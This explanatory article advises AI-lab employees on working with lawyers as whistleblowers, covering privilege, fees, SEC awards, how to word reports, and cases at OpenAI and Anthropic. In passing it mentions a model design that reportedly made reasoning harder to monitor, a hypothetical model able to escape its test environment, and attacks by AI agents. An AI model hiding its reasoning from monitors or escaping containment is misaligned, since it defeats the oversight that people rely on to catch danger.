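Privilege covers a consultation even if the worker does not hire the lawyer. It protects what she and the lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts, so she cannot make a test result secret by telling a lawyer about it. She can lose the protection by forwarding the lawyer's advice to a colleague or bringing a friend onto the call. Privilege does not apply if she uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

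AI staff may be especially tempted to ask a chatbot before a lawyer. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, warns that such conversations are not privileged and that the other side may be able to obtain them in a lawsuit. The firm reports that courts have ordered people to hand over their prompts, and that a judge in Manhattan rejected a defendant's claim of privilege in a case involving AI. An Anthropic employee who asked Claude would also leave her questions on her employer's servers.

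An NDA does not stop an employee from consulting a lawyer, but she should limit what she hands over. Outten & Golden says that a client considering a whistleblower case can generally discuss confidential company information with her attorney, with exceptions that include classified information and material covered by the company's attorney-client privilege. Suppose a lab's legal department has written a memo on whether a planned release breaks SB 53. The employee can tell her lawyer that the memo exists, but she should ask how to proceed before describing or forwarding it. She should also remember that trade-secret immunity has limits.

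The Handbook suggests bringing a short written summary of the misconduct, the evidence and any steps already taken, including the facts that don't help. It also has a long list of questions for the lawyer. For someone at an AI lab, the most useful are probably these:

- Have you dealt with my employer before, and with the lawyers it uses?
- How many whistleblowers have you represented in similar cases, and did you lead those cases or assist?
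- Which law would protect my report, and to whom would I have to make it?
- Could my evidence identify me, even if I leave my name off it?
- What are the risks if I speak to the press?
- What will this cost if we never recover any money?

Anonymity is especially hard to keep in a small research team. Devine warns that "so often, the evidence is your signature." If only five people saw a test result, the company may be able to work out who reported it. The lawyer will also ask questions, such as whether the client has her family's support and is ready for a case that could last several years.

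### Fees and awards

With an hourly fee, the client pays only for the time the lawyer spends, but the lawyer has an incentive to spend more time. The Handbook recommends setting a maximum that the lawyer may exceed only with written consent. A flat fee makes the cost certain and suits a limited job, such as reviewing a severance agreement, but it is impractical for a lawsuit of unpredictable length. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, but they can be higher. Koch recalled that Tyler Shultz, who exposed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, had to find about $400,000.

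A contingency fee is a share of the money recovered, and the client pays no fee if nothing is recovered. The Handbook gives typical shares of 30 to 33% for tips to regulators and 30 to 40% for employment cases. Leah Judge, a lawyer at Constantine Cannon, says reward lawyers should never charge by the hour. The client should still ask who pays expenses if the case fails. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials How to Work with Lawyers* (2021) warns that a contingency lawyer has little financial incentive to keep working hard if a case does not settle easily. Pro bono representation is free, but the client may still have to pay court costs. The Government Accountability Project, for example, represents clients for free while they are unemployed and without resources, but asks those in active litigation to contribute to costs according to their means.

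The SEC pays awards of 10 to 30% of the money it collects, if a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Suppose it collects $10 million from a lab that misled its investors:

| | Lowest award (10%) | Highest award (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Lawyer's fee (one third) | $333,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Left for the whistleblower, before expenses and tax | $667,000 | $2,000,000 |

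The lawyer takes a third of the whistleblower's award, not of the whole penalty. AIWI's page mistakenly states that attorneys receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. That is roughly the whistleblower's share before the lawyer's fee is deducted.

Many cases would bring no award. Foot Locker's penalty, for example, was far too small for one. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written for companies by the law firm Debevoise, reports that SEC enforcement activity and whistleblower awards have both fallen, although regulators still give priority to AI. Going public first can also put an award at risk because, Koch said, the SEC may no longer treat the information as new. The Dodd-Frank Act makes an exception for someone who was the source of the news report, but it would be foolish to rely on that exception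 without advice.

A whistleblower can claim an SEC award anonymously only if a lawyer represents her. The lawyer verifies her identity, keeps a form she has signed under penalty of perjury, submits the tip on her behalf and passes on the SEC's questions. This gives the SEC someone to hold responsible for the tip without knowing who sent it. She must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her. Anyone can send an anonymous tip without a lawyer, but someone who hires one afterwards may be too late to claim an award for that tip.

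### Concerns that pay nothing

Lawyers whose income comes from awards have good reason to prefer cases that pay, and many AI safety concerns do not. The Handbook says a lawyer cannot take a case on contingency if it is unlikely to produce a payment. A danger that breaks no law produces no penalty to share, and even when a lab breaks SB 53, that law offers no award to the person who reported it.

The incentive can also distort how a lawyer handles a case they accept. An engineer may want to delay a dangerous release, while her lawyer earns a fee only if the SEC later penalises the company for misleading investors. The lawyer might build the case around the company's public statements, even though the SEC has no power to judge whether a model is safe. That may still be the best legal route, since Dodd-Frank would protect her and SB 53 might not. But she should ask what the lawyer would advise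 if there were no award.

Nonprofits can help in some cases. Psst says it has significant experience with concerns that are "perhaps not illegal" but that the public or a regulator should know about, and it says almost everything in AI falls into this category. LASST can pay an outside lawyer in a case with no prospect of an award. Whistleblower Aid charges nothing unless it recovers money. But these groups can refuse any case, and they have their own aims. LASST also pursues lawsuits intended to change policy, and The Signals Network works closely with journalists, so a client who wants the problem fixed quietly inside the lab should say so at the start.

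Retaliation claims are easier to fund. A worker who wins one can recover lost pay and often her lawyer's fees, whether or not any award programme covers her original concern. Salaries at AI labs are high, so a strong claim could attract a contingency lawyer. High salaries also make early advice affordable. Three hours with an employment lawyer at, say, $800 an hour would cost $2,400, and the lawyer would have no stake in whether the worker's concern led to an award.

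## Raising the concern, with cases

After the first meeting, a lawyer can help an employee decide who to tell first about her concern and whether to report it anonymously. The lawyer can also tell her which documents to keep and how to word the report so that it counts as a protected disclosure.

### Whom to tell first

According to SEC data, about three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first raised the matter within their own organisation, so an internal report need not ruin a later case. The figure doesn't show how often internal reports work, because it covers only people whose tips succeeded. It leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem and those who lost their jobs and gave up.

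An employee with a safety concern has good reason to raise it internally first, because people at the lab could postpone a release tomorrow, while a regulator may take months to act on a tip. But the company would then learn of her concern before she has Dodd-Frank's protection, so her lawyer may suggest reporting to both the company and the SEC within a few days. If she reports to the SEC within 120 days of telling her employer, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on the earlier date, which protects her claim to an award but doesn't protect her job.

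Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. To win a retaliation claim, a worker normally has to show that her employer knew or suspected she had made the report. If she reports anonymously and loses her job a month later, the company can say it didn't know the report was hers. Her lawyer can keep dated proof that she wrote it and, if her managers start to treat her worse, advise her whether to reveal her name.

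### Evidence and wording

An employee can usually keep her own offer letter, equity papers and severance documents. She can also keep a dated record of whom she told and what they answered, as long as she leaves out technical detail. Taking company files is much riskier. Emailing test results to a private account, for example, gives her employer a reason to dismiss her that has nothing to do with her concern. She is usually safer noting where the files are and letting her lawyer work out how a regulator or court could obtain them. Once a dispute looks likely, she should not delete anything, including her own messages.

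The wording of a concern matters because most of these laws protect a report of a suspected violation or a specific danger, not general unease. The examples below are invented.

| Concern | Vague report | Report more likely to count |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped safety test | "I'm worried that we're rushing this launch." | "Our published framework requires a cyberattack test before release. Nobody had run it by 3 March. I believe that releasing the model now would break the framework, and therefore SB 53." |
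| A misleading claim | "The investor update feels like spin." | "The investor update reports that the model passed the test. The log shows that it failed. I believe this misleads investors." |

She does not have to be right about the law, but her belief has to be reasonable, so she should separate what she saw from what she infers. If she raises the concern in a meeting, a short email afterwards will record what she said and when.

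### What the labs' policies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and the current version promises protection from retaliation. The publication Transformer criticised the original for giving little detail about specific protections. OpenAI had also not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what comes of them. Without that information, an employee choosing between the company's hotline and a regulator cannot tell whether a report to the hotline has ever changed a decision.

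In late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch of AIWI was glad the company was doing so without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. He also wanted Anthropic to publish statistics on reports and their outcomes, but it was not yet clear whether the company would.

SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, so staff at either company should check what the policy adds. They should look at whether it covers contractors, whether a report can bypass the legal department, and whether staff may discuss a concern with an outside evaluator. A lawyer can also tell them whether the policy's promises bind the company, since employers often word such policies to avoid creating contractual rights.

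### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

In the best-documented case that lawyers ran for AI insiders, one or more people asked the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were legal. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the firm concluded that the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act and might also break federal obstruction of justice law. It filed a complaint with the SEC on behalf of one or more current or former employees, asking the agency to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they might have deterred staff from disclosing. On 1 July 2024 the firm followed up with a letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman.

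KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the firm's press release, lists four alleged defects:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
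4. Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The wording of a contract alone can break the SEC's rule against impeding tips, so the claim doesn't require proof that an OpenAI model is dangerous. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. By using this rule, the lawyers turned a worry about secrecy, which few laws covered in 2024, into a claim the SEC could investigate.

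The letter asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. It also asked the SEC to make OpenAI correct its culture of secrecy and notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC. The notice to employees was probably the most valuable request for AI safety, because it would have reached people who wrongly believed they had to stay silent.

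The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source and published a story about it on 13 July. Kohn's firm confirmed the complaint the same day but withheld the details and the names of its clients, who had not chosen when the story came out.

Senator Chuck Grassley also obtained the letter. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman and asked for answers to three questions by 15 August:

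- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions, and could it supply the new agreements?
- How many employees had asked since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI let them?
- How many SEC investigations had the company faced in that time?

An answer of zero to the second question would have been hard to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody wanted to go to the authorities or that nobody dared to ask. Senator Grassley also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. A complaint about contracts had helped bring safety testing to his attention. The following year he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

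OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty over the agreements, but it investigates in private, so this reveals little about what it did with the complaint. The word "illegal" in the firm's press release remains the lawyers' allegation, and the firm has an interest in finding securities violations because it earns its fees from SEC awards.

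### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo about protecting model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's blog post about Aschenbrenner's account, human resources officially warned him for sharing the memo.

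OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers some months earlier. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

He says that his internal report to the company's most senior people counted against him. A lawyer could have warned him that in 2024 California law was unlikely to protect a memo about weak security unless he connected the weakness to a violation of law. A lawyer might also have spotted the risk in the document he sent outside the company, but only if he had thought to ask about something he considered routine.

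### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three more researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

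OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of what happened next. OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, and reportedly found that some of the chats with him used disappearing messages.

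OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information. It has not published the details. The researchers say they heard more specific reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
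| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that Wang said she had opened the email by accident and reported the mistake within minutes. Koch and his two co-authors support AI whistleblowers and treat the dismissals as evidence that labs cannot police themselves.

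In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

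Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also asked to be told by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Those are the right questions, because nobody outside OpenAI can judge which account is closer to the truth without the answers.

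The law is less favourable to the researchers than the political reaction has been. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge the firings until more facts were known. The researchers could have a better claim if they had also reported a suspected violation inside the company and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, but nothing published so far settles either point.

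### What a lawyer could have changed

It is not publicly known whether Aschenbrenner or the three researchers took legal advice before OpenAI dismissed them, so their cases cannot show what happens to people who skip it. Advice might have helped them, though. Korbak, for example, had permission to talk to METR, and the dispute was over how he did it. A lawyer could have suggested that he ask his manager to confirm in writing what he could share and through which channel. He says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and a lawyer would have pressed for it in writing.

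A lawyer could also have advised the researchers on whether they had to unlock their phones, though they might still have lost their jobs for refusing. People who work on sensitive technology commonly use disappearing messages for security, but these look suspicious to an investigator and can erase evidence that a conversation was harmless.

None of this would have stopped OpenAI from firing them. Most US employers can fire a worker first and defend the decision later, even after receiving a lawyer's letter. But the letter can make the company more cautious and improve the worker's chances of a settlement or a successful claim.

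### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon avoided dismissal by resigning first. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

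The posts drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits them with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. That may give Coxon too much credit, since the summer's attacks by AI agents had already alarmed politicians. Still, his posts reached far more people than the SEC complaint did.

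Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he had already earned, Coxon gave up equity he would have earned by staying. A lawyer could have told him in advance how much he would lose, but probably could not have reduced the loss.

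Coxon's main criticism was that competition makes labs careless. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A researcher can make that argument without revealing a test result or a model design, so it carries much less legal risk than what OpenAI accused its researchers of doing. But it gives a regulator less to investigate. Someone who knows that a particular model failed a particular test would lose most of the value of her warning by putting it so generally.

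### Does legal caution delay warnings?

A lawyer may advise a client to wait, or to leave out the details that would make a warning persuasive. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The signatories' confidentiality agreements partly explain the missing details, but without seeing the evidence, readers had little reason to change their minds.

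Delay matters most when a release is days away. If an engineer discovers on Thursday that a model launching on Friday can escape its test environment, she should first tell someone who can stop the launch, then call a lawyer. Her employer would struggle to justify punishing her for warning the right manager.

A first call to a lawyer usually need not take long, though, and an employee can find one before she has anything to report. Raising a concern quickly also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In their letter to Altman, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would put the release schedule at risk. A lawyer might have helped the two employees present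 the problem as a possible breach of a legal duty, or take it to the state attorney general when executives dismissed it.

### Does it make safety work adversarial?

Safety research depends on people telling each other about half-formed worries. If a researcher asks her lawyer to review every message in which she raises one, her colleagues will start to choose their words carefully too, and her manager may treat an ordinary disagreement as the first step in a lawsuit. Korbak and his co-authors wrote that safety staff need to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with one another and with outside experts, which routine legal review would make harder.

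Involving lawyers can do some damage, but unclear rules and sudden dismissals probably do more. Korbak and colleagues warned that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked for well-defined procedures as well as trust. The company can set clear rules for all employees, including those without a lawyer to help them work out where the line is.

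Labs have their own reasons to do so. Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and Koch argues that good internal channels catch problems before they become crises. The need is also growing as labs invite more outside evaluators. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, so more of its staff will have to decide what they can tell an outsider. If a lab wrote down what its researchers may share with an evaluator and how, they would not need a lawyer for most of those conversations.
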